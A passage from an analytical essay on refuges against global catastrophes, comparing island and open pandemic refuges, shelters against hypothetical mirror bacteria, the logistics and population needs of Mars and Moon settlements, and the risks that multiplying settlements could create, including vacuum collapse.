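| Trinidad and Tobago | 228 | 340 |
| United States, for comparison | 255 | 299 |

Trinidad and Tobago had an estimated death rate more than 200 times New Zealand's and higher than that of the United States. The sea makes it easier to control who arrives, but governments still have to impose those controls, which is expensive for countries that depend on tourism.

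In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson compared 47 island jurisdictions with 142 others. Among the non-islands, places that scored ten points higher on a standard index of pandemic preparedness had about 27 fewer COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people. Among the islands, a higher score did not predict fewer deaths. This may be because an island that keeps the virus out has less need for laboratories and hospitals.

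### How China and Western Australia stayed open for trade

Baum and Adams argue that a pandemic refuge doesn't have to be an island or cut off from the outside. They distinguish closed refuges, which allow no outside contact, from open ones, which allow some and contain any outbreak that results. Their two main examples, China and Western Australia, were open.

By January 2022 Western Australia had recorded 0.34 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, or about nine deaths in a state of 2.7 million. In Victoria, on the other side of the country, the rate was 25. Western Australia restricted travellers even from other Australian states, but it kept exporting iron ore. Mining makes up almost half of its economy, and the state produces more than half of Australia's exports. This kind of trade suits a refuge because a ship can carry a large cargo with few people aboard.

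China was harder to protect because it borders 14 countries by land and had the first known outbreak of the disease. Officials quarantined people arriving from abroad, tested whole districts, and locked down cities when they found cases. After two people crossed from Myanmar with the virus, officials tested more than 280,000 local residents. The policy extended to animals, and Hong Kong ordered a cull of pet hamsters. By January 2022, China had reported 0.39 deaths per 100,000 people. Outside observers suspected that it had missed some, but Baum and Adams do not think this changes the overall picture.

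The entry formula helps explain why both places could trade without importing many outbreaks. Suppose one arrival in 10,000 carries the virus past quarantine. A country that admits 1,000 people a year has a 90% chance of keeping the virus out that year, while one that admits 10,000 has a 37% chance. Halving the number of arrivals reduces the risk about as much as halving the quarantine's failure rate.

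A country can also recover from a leak, unlike a sealed bunker with one shared air supply. If officials isolate people quickly enough that each case infects fewer than one other person on average, the outbreak dies out. China did this repeatedly until the virus became too infectious.

#### How the closures ended

The Omicron variant, which spread much faster than earlier ones, ended both refuges. In Western Australia, cases rose after the government slightly relaxed its border rules in February 2022, and the state opened its border in March. Most residents were vaccinated by then, so staying closed would have brought less benefit and greater drawbacks. Baum and Adams call the policy a success because it kept the virus almost entirely out until the state was ready for it.

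China's exit from zero-COVID went much worse. In early 2022, many people died in Hong Kong, and a strict lockdown in Shanghai caused food shortages. The government kept its restrictions until December, when, after public protests, it dropped most of them within weeks. The virus infected most of the population that winter. Outside estimates of deaths range from several hundred thousand to nearly two million, far above the official count.

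The comparison suggests that an open refuge needs a plan for reopening as well as for closing. Without a vaccine, there might be no good time to reopen until the disease had died out everywhere else. Baum and Adams suggest that a pathogen as infectious as Omicron may get into any refuge that still allows contact with the outside. But a fully closed country would give up trade and again face the problem of doing without imported fuel and spare parts.

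COVID-19 is only a partial guide to a pandemic that could threaten human survival. Baum and Adams put its death rate among confirmed cases at 1.9%, compared with 11% for the 2003 SARS outbreak. A deadlier disease would probably make people more willing to keep borders closed. But any infection that got through would do more damage, and the disease might kill border staff or frighten them away.

If a large open refuge did keep the threat out, it could do far more for recovery than a bunker. Baum and Adams argue that a catastrophe that left China largely unharmed would almost certainly not end civilisation, because China could keep industry, science and trade going on its own. It might also develop a vaccine for survivors elsewhere.

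### Which islands rank highest

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, scored 20 island states between 0 and 1. They considered only sovereign states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders, since a smaller population might be unable to rebuild a technological society. According to ScienceAlert, they also excluded states with a bridge to another country. The scores covered nine areas related to location, population, resources and society.

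Australia came first with a score of 0.71, followed by New Zealand with 0.68 and Iceland with 0.64. No other country reached 0.5, according to IFLScience's *If Disease X Hits, Study Suggests This Is Where Humanity Should Go*, which lists Malta and Japan as the next two. Iceland's main weakness was limited food production. Boyd and Wilson updated the ranking in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, which uses 14 indices and looks at how the islands did early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The same three countries led, with scores of 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58.

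These three also had the lowest estimated death rates among the islands in the table above, which gives the method some support. But Trinidad and Tobago, also in the table, made the top ten and did worse than the United States. A high score seems to reflect how well a country could rebuild at least as much as how well it could keep a disease out. Boyd and Wilson acknowledged in 2020 that they had not explored how quickly each country could close its borders. They also asked whether it might be better to prepare a large island within a country, such as Tasmania or the South Island of New Zealand. Western Australia's record suggests this could work, provided the regional government can turn away its own country's citizens.

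### A release in many places at once

A pandemic that starts in one place gives distant places time to react. Wilson points out that SARS spread slowly enough that some countries could have closed their borders before it arrived. An attacker who released a disease in many places at once could eliminate that time, and the disease might already be inside New Zealand when its government heard of the first case. Islands that depend on a warning from elsewhere would lose most of their advantage, but a refuge that had been closed for months would not.

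The attacker would still have trouble reaching people who receive no visitors. Beckstead thinks infecting the largely uncontacted peoples would take a special effort, though a determined attacker might make that effort, or the disease might reach them through animals. If each of the 196 groups independently had only a 5% chance of escaping infection, the chance that none escaped would be about 1 in 23,000.

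That figure is too optimistic because the groups are not independent. Most of them live in the Amazon basin, where one infected animal species could threaten many groups. Still, the pandemic would stop most of the logging and mining that now brings outsiders to them. The greatest danger might come later, if a survivor who still carried the disease went looking for other people.

Beckstead also quotes the immunologist Peter Doherty, who thinks no pandemic is likely to wipe out humanity, since our ancestors survived smallpox, tuberculosis and plague without modern medicine. Their survival is good evidence about natural diseases but weaker evidence about a deliberate attack, because nobody tried to make those diseases reach every group of people.

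### Mirror bacteria

Keeping people apart would do much less against a microbe that could live in soil and water and infect people from there. The most serious proposed example is mirror bacteria. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) describes mirror life as still strictly hypothetical.

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life makes its DNA from right-handed building blocks and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of each. An existing microbe could not evolve into one, because all of these molecules would have to reverse at once, so a mirror bacterium could come only from a laboratory.

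*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains why such a microbe might persist. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, and might not recognise mirror-image ones. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, many predators might be unable to digest it, and most of the antibiotics that other microbes make might not work on it. It would have trouble using many nutrients because they would have the wrong handedness. But other nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria could grow on the amounts of these available in many natural environments.

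Some of the 38 scientists behind the warning had once hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most were at first sceptical of the danger. They could not rule out that a mirror microbe would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought drugs and resistant crops could protect only some people and places, because nobody could deploy them across the whole planet. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, and judged that the ability to create them was probably at least ten years away.

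#### The response in 2025 and 2026

Several US research funders have since said they will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Carnegie Endowment (2025) also expects containment and countermeasures to fail, and warns that mirror bacteria could arrive sooner than the ten-year estimate suggests. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, put prevention first because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to work with China on shared restraint and to promise never to develop mirror life.

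*Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026) used population models to study how mirror bacteria would compete with ordinary microbes. A shortage of usable nutrients and competition from established species limited them across a broad range of modelled conditions. This is a serious objection to the idea that mirror bacteria would spread widely, but its strength depends on what normally keeps bacteria in check. In many soils and inside animals, viruses, predators and immune defences kill a large share of bacteria, and mirror bacteria might escape all three. A microbe that competed badly in soil could still be deadly in a body that failed to fight it. A direct test would require making the organism, so this uncertainty may be permanent.

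Some preparation is possible without creating anything dangerous. *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* reports that mice made antibodies against small mirror-image protein fragments, which suggests that vaccines could work. They might protect people, but they would not save wild plants or most crops. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reports on a possible way to detect mirror life. People in a refuge could use detection to decide when to close the door and whether it was safe to open it again.

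### Living behind filters

Horn proposes an inflatable shelter against this threat and calculates how effective its filters would have to be. Four people need at most about 160 cubic metres of fresh air a day, including a generous margin, which Horn rounds up to 100,000 cubic metres a year. The dustiest storms on record contained about 10 million living microbes per cubic metre, so Horn plans for a trillion bacteria reaching the filters each year. To be safe, Horn assumes that a single bacterium that got through could kill everyone inside. To keep that risk to 1% a year, the filters must let through no more than one bacterium in 100 trillion.

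Nobody has shown that a shelter can meet this standard. Horn's best evidence comes from tests at Los Alamos, where filters in series cleaned plutonium dust from the air. On average they let through one particle in a trillion, and in the worst case one in ten billion. In Horn's scenario, between one and 100 bacteria would then enter the shelter each year. Extra filters might reduce this enough to meet the standard, but leaks around them, the waste outlet and the airlock would then matter more.

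People would also have to go outside sometimes, to fetch parts or repair a pump. The best protective suits Horn found let in about one particle in 50,000. Horn calculates that even one hour outdoors would require protection about 200 times better.

*Surviving mirror life* proposes turning ordinary buildings into shelters by sealing leaks and blowing in filtered air with furnace or ventilation fans. This could protect far more people than purpose-built shelters. But the filters would remove only 99.999% of fine particles, so under Horn's assumptions about outdoor air, some 10 million bacteria a year would still reach each group of four people. These shelters would help only if the outdoor air were far cleaner than Horn assumes, or if people could survive breathing in some mirror bacteria. Both are possible, and *Surviving mirror life* stresses that the requirements are uncertain. RAND has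 also studied pressurised, filtered shelters for a pathogen that persists in the environment.

#### If the outside never becomes safe

A small risk each year adds up over a long stay. At Horn's target of a 1% risk of contamination per year, a shelter has a 61% chance of staying uncontaminated for 50 years and a 37% chance for a century. Of forty such shelters, housing 160 people in total at the start, about 24 would still be clean after 50 years, even if nothing else went wrong.

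Something else would almost certainly go wrong first. No existing refuge can grow all its food indoors and make its own filters, fans and medicines, so q would be nearly zero if the outdoors stayed deadly. As with extreme warming, only a self-sufficient community could last indefinitely. It would have some advantages over a town on Mars, including normal gravity, air that is breathable once filtered, and metal to salvage from abandoned cities.

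A temporary shelter could still help if someone used the time to solve the problem. Horn sees shelters as a way to keep more people alive until work elsewhere makes it possible to live outside again. That work would need laboratories, factories and protected farmland, which a few families in plastic tents could not provide. The shelters would therefore be most useful to the people who run the electricity grid, grow food and develop vaccines. Even then, the shelters might only postpone deaths if no vaccine or resistant crop worked well enough.

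## What a settlement on another world would add

Mirror bacteria would have nothing to live on outside a town on Mars, so settlers would not need to filter them out for centuries, as people in a sealed town on Earth might. Distance removes some dangers completely, but settlers would have to make or import things that Earth provides naturally.

Most catastrophes would leave Earth far easier to live on than Mars. Even after an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, survivors would have air at normal pressure, plenty of water and normal gravity. Air pressure on Mars is less than 1% of Earth's. A Mars settlement would therefore add protection only against catastrophes that would kill the people in a good refuge on Earth but spare the settlers.

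### Living on deliveries

A base that depends on Earth for even one essential item has a q near zero, because it would outlast Earth only until that item ran out. Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously for more than 25 years, but they rely on cargo ships and can come home in an emergency.

A base can seem more independent than it is. Turyshev gives the example of a workshop that supplies a base with 100 tonnes of equipment a year. Over ten years, the workshop cuts the base's imports from 1,000 tonnes to 419 tonnes, including the workshop's own machinery and the products the base needs during the three years the workshop takes to reach full output. After those three years, the base makes all its own equipment of this type, but the workshop still needs about 16 tonnes of materials and spare parts from Earth each year and would stop without them.

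Cheaper rockets could even delay a base's independence from Earth. They make the base easier to supply, but they also make imports cheaper than local products, so a base run as a business might never build the factories it would need if Earth were lost.

### What a thousand residents would need

Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculated in October 2026 what it would take to keep 1,000 people alive in a settlement. In the example, each resident needs 30 tonnes of equipment, half of it industrial machinery, vehicles and tools. Life-support equipment lasts about 10 years and pressure walls about 50. On average, the settlement must replace 1.5 tonnes of equipment per resident each year. Population growth of 1% a year adds 0.3 tonnes per resident, bringing the total to about 1.8 tonnes per resident, or 1,800 tonnes for the settlement, a year.

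The settlement needs an average of 11.8 megawatts (MW) of electricity even if all this equipment comes from Earth. Lamps for the crops use 6.7 MW, and removing the moisture the plants give off takes another 2.1 MW. Making the equipment locally raises the total to 19.5 MW, with a range of 17 to 26 MW depending on how long the equipment lasts. The small space reactor that NASA has tested on the ground produced only kilowatts.

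These lifetimes are assumptions, since nobody has run such machinery on Mars for decades. The calculation gives the electricity required to produce 1,800 tonnes of equipment, but it doesn't show that 1,000 people could make every product they need, including parts such as sensors that extra steel can't replace.

#### Building it up

If all the settlement's equipment came from Earth, delivering it along with the first stocks of food and air would take 1,529 successful landings of 20 tonnes each. The heaviest machines landed on Mars so far weighed about one tonne. Launch windows to Mars open about every 26 months. With 100 landings per window, the deliveries would take 16 windows, or more than 32 years from the first to the last. Making 90% of the equipment on Mars would reduce the total to 179 landings over two windows, but the settlers would first need the machinery to make 27,000 tonnes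 of equipment.

Equipment also wears out while the settlement is growing. A settlement that starts with 3,000 tonnes of equipment and adds 3,000 tonnes a year reaches its target of 30,000 tonnes in about 13 years, compared with nine if nothing wore out. If it adds only 1,000 tonnes a year, it never gets beyond about 19,900 tonnes, because by then equipment fails as fast as it arrives.

Settlers would need thick roofs as well, because Mars has little air to block cosmic radiation. To meet the radiation limit in Turyshev's example, they would have to pile about 63,000 tonnes of rock and soil on each hectare of living space, while a mine on Earth already has this protection.

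#### When a delivery fails

If the settlement misses one launch window, 52 months pass between arrivals. A thousand people eat about 226 tonnes of dry food a year, so they would need almost 1,000 tonnes to get through that time without crops.

Medicines and medical tests are harder to store. Turyshev cites shelf-life records for 91 medicines on the space station, 54 of which had a maximum labelled life of three years or less. Many drugs remain effective after their labelled expiry date, but doctors could not count on it. A blood analyser on the station used cartridges that expired after six months, which is 12% of the 52-month gap. Storing extra cartridges from the same batch would not help, because they would all expire at the same time.

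### Whether children could grow up there

Nobody has been pregnant, given birth or grown up in space. A refuge on Earth has normal gravity, but gravity on Mars is 38% as strong, and researchers don't know whether that is enough for healthy development.

Experiments on mice give reasons for caution about living in low gravity. In one, two-thirds of Earth's gravity preserved the muscle function that researchers measured, but one-third only partly protected it. Mars's gravity is between these levels, much closer to the lower one. In other experiments, mice that spent less than four weeks at the Moon's gravity, one-sixth of Earth's, had almost 30% less spongy bone in part of the thigh than mice on the ground.

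Some early stages of reproduction have gone well. Mouse embryos developed for four days on the space station, and freeze-dried mouse sperm stored there for almost six years produced healthy young on Earth. But neither experiment included a pregnancy in space. In another study, female mice became pregnant after 42 days in orbit, but their daughters had fewer litters, and their granddaughters had fewer eggs in reserve. The cause could have been weightlessness, radiation or the stress of the flight.

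In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, the philosopher Gottlieb suggests building centres in orbit around Mars that spin fast enough to simulate Earth's gravity, so that people could have children there. A habitat that turned twice a minute would need a radius of 224 metres. Turyshev points out that two small modules could circle each other at the ends of a long cable, instead of forming a giant wheel. But nobody has lived in such a habitat, and if children had to spend years in one, the settlement would have to maintain another essential system without help from Earth.

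Even after a successful pregnancy on Mars, researchers would need decades to see whether the child grew up healthy and could have healthy children. This is one reason Turyshev gives no date for independence. He thinks that with steady funding, pilot projects in robotic mining, repairable habitats and gravity research are realistic within 10 to 20 years. Broad local industry would take several decades more.

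### How many settlers it would take

Estimates of the smallest workable population on Mars range from 22 people to about a million, largely because they assume different amounts of help from Earth.

The estimate of 22 people comes from a 2023 computer simulation by a team at George Mason University, but the simulated base received regular supplies from Earth. In 2020 the engineer Jean-Marc Salotti calculated that 110 people could survive without such supplies. He compared the hours of work survival would require with the hours the settlers could provide, so his result depends on how much work they could save by sharing tools and buildings.

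A settlement of 110 people would have few to spare for specialised work or to cover for illness. Turyshev calculates that staffing one job day and night takes about five people, after allowing for leave and training. Twenty such jobs would take about 100 people, which is nearly all of Salotti's settlers even if the children are counted.

Gottlieb cites the astronomer Chris Impey's estimate that a settlement would need about 5,000 people to survive over the long term. Turyshev's genetic calculation shows how much such figures depend on the amount of inbreeding allowed. Keeping inbreeding below 5% over 40 generations, or roughly a thousand years, requires an effective population of about 390, while keeping it below 1% requires about 1,990. Neither limit is a proven safety threshold, and the actual population would have to be larger than the effective one. Turyshev concludes that no single founding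 number would suit every settlement.

SpaceX founder Elon Musk has long spoken of a self-sustaining Mars city of about a million people. At 30 tonnes of equipment per person, the city would need 30 million tonnes. Even at only $100 per kilogram, delivering the first set from Earth would cost $3 trillion, not including the cost of making it.

An independent settlement would probably need more people to sustain its industry than to avoid inbreeding. A few thousand people could keep inbreeding low, but even New Zealand's five million people depend on imported parts. If the parts ran out, New Zealanders could return to 18th-century farming. Settlers on Mars would have no such fallback, because even the simplest life there depends on pumps, seals and air-processing equipment.

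### The Moon first

SpaceX now plans to build a city on the Moon before one on Mars. In July 2026, according to TMTPost's *马斯克绘太空蓝图*, Musk expected to land astronauts on the Moon in two to three years and to have a self-sufficient city there within ten. He hoped to send people to Mars within five years and thousands within ten to twelve. His earlier dates were too optimistic. In 2017, he aimed to send the first crew to Mars in 2024.

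NASA's announced plans are more modest. Turyshev reports that Artemis III is due to test equipment in orbit in 2027. Artemis IV is due to land two astronauts on the Moon in early 2028 for about a week. According to a government audit in March 2026, more than ten tanker flights would first have to bring fuel to SpaceX's lander in orbit. SpaceX had not yet demonstrated this type of refuelling then.

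Turyshev considers a first crewed expedition to Mars within 10 to 20 years possible but optimistic. Uncrewed ships would have to arrive first and prove that the equipment worked. In his simplest schedule, the crew would reach Mars about three years after the first of these ships left Earth, or five years if the tests took longer.

A supplied base would be easier to run on the Moon than on Mars, but an independent settlement would be harder to achieve. A ship can reach the Moon in a few days and can leave in any month. The Moon has almost no air, while settlers on Mars could take carbon dioxide and nitrogen from the atmosphere. Most places on the Moon also have two weeks of darkness at a time. To supply 10 MW through one lunar night, a settlement would need about 13,400 tonnes of battery cells, although a reactor or a sunnier site near a pole could reduce this. The Moon's gravity is also weaker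 than that of Mars, which adds to the uncertainty about children.

### Why an archive is not a refuge

In December 2026 Musk proposed storing human knowledge on the Moon and Mars in case of a global catastrophe. According to Tribuna's *Elon Musk propone resguardar el conocimiento humano en la Luna y Marte* (2026), he suggested engraving it with lasers on stone or another durable material that would need no electricity. He feared a repeat of what happened after the fall of Rome, when people lost the skills to build some large works. The proposal has no budget, launch date or assigned SpaceX mission. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026) adds that Musk hasn't explained how later generations would access the archive, and calls his account of Rome somewhat simplified, since crafts and engineering continued to develop elsewhere.

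In *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity*, Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb (2022) had already proposed a digital archive on the Moon. It would hold about 30 million books, 84 million research articles, films, satellite images and the genetic information of known species. It would also record the events leading up to a catastrophe, like the black box on an aircraft. Lasers on Earth would send it new material. In a 2013 test, NASA sent data to lunar orbit at about 20 million bits per second. At that speed, sending a year's new books and articles would take about seven weeks. The link back to Earth was much faster, at 622 million bits per second.

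An archive on the Moon cannot keep anyone alive, so its q is zero. If everyone on Earth died and nobody lived elsewhere, no one would be left to read it. If people on Earth survived but lost modern industry, they would have to rebuild much of that industry before they could reach the archive, and by then they would no longer need most of its instructions.

Ezell and colleagues avoid part of this problem by designing the archive for people living on the Moon, who could repair it and replace old equipment. The data would then not have to last millions of years without maintenance. But Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that recovery would still depend on whether the settlement was self-sufficient or could otherwise serve as a refuge. When they wrote, NASA planned to have a lunar base camp by the end of the decade. A week-long visit in 2028 would not provide the permanent staff needed to maintain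 the archive.

Copies of information kept on Earth would be far more useful to survivors here than copies kept on another world. The Memory of Mankind project already stores information on ceramic tablets in a salt mine, but Ezell and colleagues object that survivors might not know about such archives or might take a long time to find them. The simplest answer is to put printed manuals in many libraries, farms and refuges, where people would find them.

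### Comparing a settlement with a refuge on Earth

Turyshev offers a test for whether a settlement is worth more than a cheaper alternative on Earth. If the two have no other benefits, the settlement is the better choice only when

P × (q − e) > extra cost ÷ V

Here P is the chance of a catastrophe that would otherwise end humanity, q is the chance that the settlement survives it, and e is the share of such catastrophes in which the alternative on Earth prevents the loss of humanity. V is the value society places on avoiding that loss.

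In Turyshev's example, the settlement's extra cost is one thousandth of V, and the rival works half the time. If q is 0.9, the settlement's advantage is 40 percentage points, so P must be above 0.001 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25%. If q is 0.6, the advantage is 10 points, and P must be above 1%. If q is 0.5 or less, the settlement fails the test however likely the catastrophe is.

Delay makes the test harder to pass. In the earlier example of a settlement that took 30 years to become independent, the delay reduced q from 0.9 to an average of 0.63 over the century. Compared with an alternative that is ready immediately, P would then have to exceed about 0.77%.

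People will disagree about V. If the settlement cost $100 billion more than the rival, the example would imply that avoiding extinction is worth $100 trillion, or a little less than a year of the world's economic output. Anyone who gives much weight to future generations would choose a far higher V, which would make the extra cost matter much less. But $100 billion could buy five to fifty of Jebari's underground refuges, at $2 billion to $20 billion each. If these had different designs, e might rise well above one half.

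A society could also build both. Suppose a refuge on Earth survives 50% of catastrophes and a settlement survives 60%. If they fail independently, at least one survives 80% of the time. If the settlement survives every catastrophe that the refuge does, the figure is only 60%. A settlement therefore adds most when it survives catastrophes that refuges on Earth would not.

### Which hazards favour another world

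The table assumes that the settlement can already live without Earth. Otherwise, the refuge on Earth would win in nearly every row.

| Hazard | Better refuge | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter, eruption or most asteroid impacts | Earth | Stored or indoor-grown food is enough |
| Disease that spreads only between people | About equal | A closed refuge on Earth can also avoid contact |
| Microbe that stays deadly outdoors | Another world | Filters on Earth would have to work indefinitely |
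| Worldwide fallout that lasts for decades | Another world | No bunker has run for 50 years without new parts |
| Extreme warming | Earth | Cooling a building is easier than living on Mars |
| Nearby supernova | Earth | The radiation would reach both, and Earth has thicker air |
| Destruction of Earth's surface or the whole planet | Another world | Nobody on Earth would survive |

Distance protects a settlement from human disease mainly by delaying visitors. A trip to Mars takes about six to nine months, so an infection would usually become apparent before the ship arrived, although a disease that people can carry for years without symptoms could still reach the settlement. A trip to the Moon takes only days, so a lunar settlement would need the same quarantine as an island. A bunker that admitted nobody could protect its occupants from disease as well as a Mars settlement could, at far lower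 cost.

Persistent microbes, such as mirror bacteria, would remain dangerous after people stopped travelling, so they would probably get into even a good shelter on Earth eventually. On Mars, the risk of contamination from Earth would almost disappear once the last ship had arrived and everyone aboard had proved healthy. This is probably the most plausible danger for which another world would be clearly better than a shelter on Earth, although mirror bacteria remain hypothetical.

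A Mars settlement's advantage against fallout matters only if someone could contaminate the whole Earth, because people in any fairly clean region would be better off than the settlers.

A settlement on another world would add the most protection against events that destroy Earth or make its entire surface uninhabitable. An object several hundred kilometres across could boil the oceans and kill people even in deep mines. But nothing that large has struck Earth for more than three billion years, and the known asteroids of that size do not cross its orbit. Physicists have also studied whether an experiment could create a form of matter that would convert the whole planet into more of the same matter. They consider this extremely unlikely, since cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without this happening.

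Smaller asteroids are far more common, but people may be able to deflect them. NASA's DART mission hit an asteroid's small moon and changed the moon's orbital period by 33 minutes. The same technique could protect everyone on Earth from some impacts if astronomers found the asteroid early enough.

### Gottlieb's case for settlement

Gottlieb was responding to the philosopher Ian Stoner, who argued that people should not colonise Mars because it would damage a place of great scientific interest. Stoner also doubted that a colony would do much to help humanity survive. He thought people would take war and environmental destruction with them, and that even an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs would probably not wipe out humanity.

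Gottlieb points out that a nuclear war on Earth need not break out on Mars too, even if the settlers there are just as capable of fighting one. The same is true of a pandemic. A settlement can be vulnerable to the same kinds of disaster as Earth and still survive, as long as they don't happen in both places at the same time.

Gottlieb's comparison with refuges on Earth is weaker. He describes the alternative to a space programme as huge bunkers with provisions for thousands of years, but after a nuclear winter people would need about ten years of food. He also cites Beckstead's doubts about refuges, but Beckstead mainly doubts that the people in a refuge would be the only survivors. If others would survive on Earth anyway, humanity would need neither a refuge nor a Mars colony to continue.

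Gottlieb thinks that even a risky attempt to colonise Mars could be worthwhile. He imagines a newly discovered pyramid that contains the best hope of curing cancer. Opening the pyramid would destroy it and give only a 30% chance of getting the cure. Gottlieb expects most people to approve of opening it, and thinks they should approve of colonising Mars for similar reasons, since saving humanity matters even more. The example strongly supports the idea that a small chance of a great benefit can outweigh damage to a scientific site.

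But Gottlieb assumes the 30% chance of a successful colony rather than deriving it, though he calls it conservative. On Turyshev's test, a settlement with a q of 0.3 would be a worse choice than a refuge on Earth that worked half the time. It could still be the better choice for a hazard that nearly always defeated refuges on Earth. If e were 0.1 and the extra cost were the same, P would have to be above 0.5%.

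Turyshev's test also leaves out Gottlieb's argument that Mars could be a stepping stone. Even if Mars turned out to be a poor refuge, settlers might produce rocket fuel there and learn how to reach better places. That possibility has some value, though how much is hard to estimate. Research stations might provide much of the same experience without a permanent city.

Gottlieb is right that waiting for a clear threat would be a mistake, because a settlement would take decades to build. He compares waiting to buying health insurance only when near death. Without sending thousands of people to Mars, researchers could start by studying pregnancy in animals at different levels of gravity, testing sealed habitats through repeated breakdowns, and building workshops that can replace their own machines. The habitats and workshops would also make refuges on Earth last longer, even if nobody ever settled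 Mars.

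## Dangers that settlements carry with them or create

A self-sufficient town on Mars could outlive a microbe that made Earth uninhabitable, but distance would not protect it from its own laboratories, weapons and rulers. Settlements could also create new dangers. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expanding into space would make humanity less likely to survive. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) lists his six reasons: settlements would create new opportunities for war, turn asteroids into weapons, weaken the rules on dangerous technology, make totalitarian rule more likely, split humanity into groups alien to one another, and produce threats nobody has yet imagined.

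### When more places mean more risk

Suppose any of N settlements could start a disaster that reaches all the others, and each has a chance r of doing so in a given century, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − r)^N

By contrast, adding settlements lowers the chance that disasters confined to one site will destroy them all. If each of N settlements has a chance p of being destroyed by a local disaster in a given century, the chance of losing all of them in that century is p^N, as with independent refuges. The table uses invented values of 10% for p and 0.1% for r, and assumes that survivors resettle any lost sites before the next century.

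| Settlements | Local disasters destroy them all | One of them starts a shared disaster | Either happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 63% | 63% |

Three settlements are safest in this example, and a hundred are barely safer than one. When r is small, adding a settlement to N existing ones lowers the total risk only if p^N × (1 − p) is greater than r. The second settlement is therefore the most valuable, but even that one raises the total risk if local disasters were already very unlikely to kill everyone.

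JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that once humanity has spread through the galaxy, a disaster that destroys every settlement becomes almost certain, even if each star system is very unlikely to cause one. In a comment on the essay, Toby Ord worked through an example in which each planet has a 10% chance per century of a local disaster and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster that destroys all the planets. Six planets are safest, with a total risk of about seven in a million per century. With a million planets, the risk is 63%.

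Extra settlements also create more opportunities for shared disasters, which Ord had not previously noticed. With 100 billion settled systems, he wrote, the galaxy would undergo "100 billion centuries worth of this risk per century". To keep the total risk at 1% per century, each system's risk could be no more than one in ten trillion. Ord thinks humanity might get its own risk down to 1% within a few centuries, but he is less sure that one in ten trillion is possible.

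Ord suggests that a well-governed star system can restrain its most reckless citizens, while nobody may be able to restrain a reckless system. If so, N is the number of independent governments capable of starting the disaster, not the number of settlements or people. A thousand mining camps under one competent authority might add little to the risk, while ten rival states could add much more.

### Technology that any settlement could build

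The same invention can endanger one settlement or all of them. If mirror bacteria escaped from a laboratory that made them on Mars, they could kill everyone in the settlement there, but they would threaten people on the Moon only if a ship carried them over. More settlements would improve the odds that someone survived, unless every settlement with enough knowledge of biology eventually made the same mistake.

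Roy (2020), in a review of Deudney's *Dark Skies*, suggests doing dangerous research at isolated stations in space that people could destroy if something escaped. Deudney, however, expects distance to weaken the restraints on such work. Both could be right, since a remote laboratory endangers fewer neighbours but is harder to inspect.

Machines that copy themselves and travel between stars would be more likely to cause a shared disaster. JordanStone guesses that spacecraft programmed to seek out and destroy civilisations would have a 75% chance of ending one that spanned the galaxy. A reader replied that advanced societies could watch for such machines and destroy them before they became too powerful. If that defence worked, the machines might destroy only a few settlements, and having more settlements would again make survival more likely.

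#### Vacuum collapse

Vacuum collapse, or vacuum decay, is the clearest example of a shared disaster because nothing can block it. Even empty space contains fields. These seem to have settled into a stable state, but it may be only fairly stable, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. If a state of lower energy exists, a chance quantum event or an extreme concentration of energy could shift a tiny region of space into it.

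Whether that region then grows depends on its size. The wall of a bubble with radius R costs energy in proportion to its area, while the new state inside releases energy in proportion to its volume. If σ is the cost per unit of area and ε is the energy released per unit of volume, the total energy is

4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

A very small bubble of lower-energy vacuum shrinks because enlarging its wall would take more energy than the growing interior would release. Once the radius passes 2σ/ε, where σ is the wall's energy per unit area and ε is the difference in energy density between the outside and the inside, growth releases more energy than it takes, so the bubble keeps expanding. The released energy soon accelerates the wall to nearly the speed of light. People in its path would have almost no warning, since light from the bubble would arrive only just before the wall did. Inside, particles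 and forces would behave differently, and atoms as we know them could not survive.

Measurements of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that empty space may have a lower-energy state it could collapse into. This assumes that current particle theory holds at energies far beyond any experiment. If it does, the expected wait for a spontaneous collapse is vastly longer than the age of the universe. Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, says physicists lack the complete theory needed to settle the question, and calls the idea that space is only fairly stable "pure speculation".

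Settlements would add to this risk only if people could trigger a collapse. As with experiments that might convert the planet's matter, the long record of harmless cosmic-ray collisions is good evidence that present machines are safe, but weaker evidence that a future machine able to focus the output of a whole star would be.

JordanStone puts the chance that vacuum collapse is possible at 50%, and thinks sufficiently advanced technology could cause anything the laws of physics permit. The reader who doubted the danger from self-replicating spacecraft objected that physicists can describe things nobody could ever build, such as a black hole with far more mass than the observable universe contains. The reader added that a survey behind JordanStone's estimate gave a much lower probability that people could trigger a collapse.

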